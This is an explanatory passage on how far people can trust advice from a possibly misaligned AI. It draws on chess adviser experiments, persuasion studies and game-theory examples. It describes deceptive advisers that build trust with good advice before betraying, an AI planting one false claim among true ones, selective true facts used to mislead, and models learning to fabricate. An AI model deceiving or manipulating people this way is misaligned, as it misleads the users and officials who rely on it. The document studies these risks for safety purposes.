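In these experiments the adviser knows one fact that the listener doesn't, but an AI may also be much better than the listener at the whole task. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes studying this situation with chess programs that advise a weaker player. Some programs would be trained to help the player win and others to make the player lose. The player would know the odds of getting each kind but not which one was giving the advice.

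Miller and colleagues mainly wanted to learn when the player would stop listening to the adviser. If players ignored it whenever the chance that it was friendly fell below 40%, that would be worse news than if they did so only below 20%. This cutoff would be an experimental counterpart to the threshold that Dworczak and Smolin derive. Miller and colleagues also foresaw that a friendly adviser might have to recommend moves that look good as well as being good, because the best moves can look strange to a weaker player.

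A group of amateurs later tried something similar without special programs. *Deception Chess*, an internet forum post, describes a game between Alex, a weak player, and a somewhat stronger computer. Three better players advised Alex. One was honest and two wanted him to lose, and Alex didn't know which was which.

Alex won, but at the end he thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser. That liar had given almost entirely good advice in order to betray Alex later, as the hostile adviser does in Sobel's model, but the computer lost before he could. At one point the liar invented a danger to talk Alex out of a move that the honest adviser recommended. The danger turned out to be real, so the lie saved Alex from a serious mistake.

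The honest adviser had more trouble being believed. Near the end, he suggested giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning position, but nobody trusted the idea. He later wondered whether he should have kept quiet about good moves that looked suspicious. The good adviser in Morris's model distorts advice for much the same reason.

Alex said he concentrated on judging the moves instead of the advisers, and treated agreement among all three as a strong signal. He could often recognise a good move that he would never have found on his own. This made the advice useful even though he was wrong about who was honest. It also means the game wasn't pure cheap talk, because Alex could partly check each suggestion before acting on it.

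That ability probably shrinks as the gap in skill grows. The organiser managed only one more game, in which a near-beginner had much stronger advisers, again one honest and two lying. The beginner lost after following a liar's advice while short of time, although the honest adviser had called the move a terrible blunder. One win and one loss are weak evidence, and the players differed in more than skill. But the second game is closer to the situation of someone advised by a far more capable AI.

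### How far an AI can move opinion

Language models are now better at persuading people than the best human persuaders, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) used 18,978 conversations to compare AI systems with ordinary people, professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their own topics, prepared in advance and competed for £1,000 bonuses. In another test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

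The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. Experts who had practised against the AI could match it when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Hackenburg's summary for Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion* suggests that AI companies and regulators could impose such limits.

This doesn't prove that people reason badly, since someone who hears more relevant facts should change their mind more if the facts are true and fairly chosen. But a capable AI could probably find twenty supporting facts for either side of most political questions. If it could do this equally well whichever side was right, by Bayes' rule the listener could learn nothing from the number of facts. Such an AI could easily mislead people who respond to the amount of information, even if every fact was true.

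The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a politician whose AI has been right about almost everything will have good reason to believe it, so the usual picture of a salesman and a wary customer is wrong. Even a politician who reasons correctly won't single out the one false claim, for example that a long-serving colleague is disloyal. If 98% of the AI's surprising claims have been true, a Bayesian would normally believe the next one too.

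The post makes an argument but does not test it. None of the experiments described here studied people who had come to depend on one AI for important work.

### Which departures from theory make advice safer

An adviser that is less strategic than the theory assumes is safer to follow. In the policy example, suppose the official thinks there is a 30% chance that the AI is aligned. If a misaligned AI always calls bad policies good, the official loses an average of 0.2 per policy by following its advice, and so should ignore it. If it calls bad policies good only 40% of the time, about as often as Chung and Harbaugh's better-paid advisers did, the official gains an average of 0.22 per policy by following it.

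The danger is that people get used to this. If a later version of the AI lied every time, an official who kept following it out of habit would go from gaining 0.22 to losing 0.2. The evidence suggests such a change is possible, since the reasoning models could work out the equilibrium when given a hint, and the models that Wei and colleagues trained learned to fabricate within 100 training steps. A good experience with today's models is therefore weak evidence about models that have had more training in getting people to agree with them.

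Trusting the AI too much is dangerous mainly when its bias is large. With a bias of 1, the AI would always ask for the largest budget, and a listener who granted the request would lose 1/3 on average, four times the loss from ignoring the AI. Too much suspicion is safer, but it wastes good advice, as happened with the clients who rejected most recommendations of the better-paying project.

Chung and Harbaugh's clients were too cautious about a bias they knew of and too trusting of recommendations they saw no reason to suspect. People seem likely to make the same mistakes with advice from an AI. A user who knows that a shopping assistant earns a commission may discount its advice too much. If training has given an AI an aim that nobody intended, its users have no particular recommendation to suspect, so they may trust its advice too much.

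Uncertainty about the adviser's aims can occasionally help the listener, as in the budget example where the AI might be biased in either direction. In the laboratory, though, this uncertainty made advice worse, even though the clients knew the exact odds that their adviser was biased, which nobody can tell the users of an AI. Each client also heard from ten different advisers, so the honest ones made up for the habitual liars, a protection that people who all consult the same model don't have.
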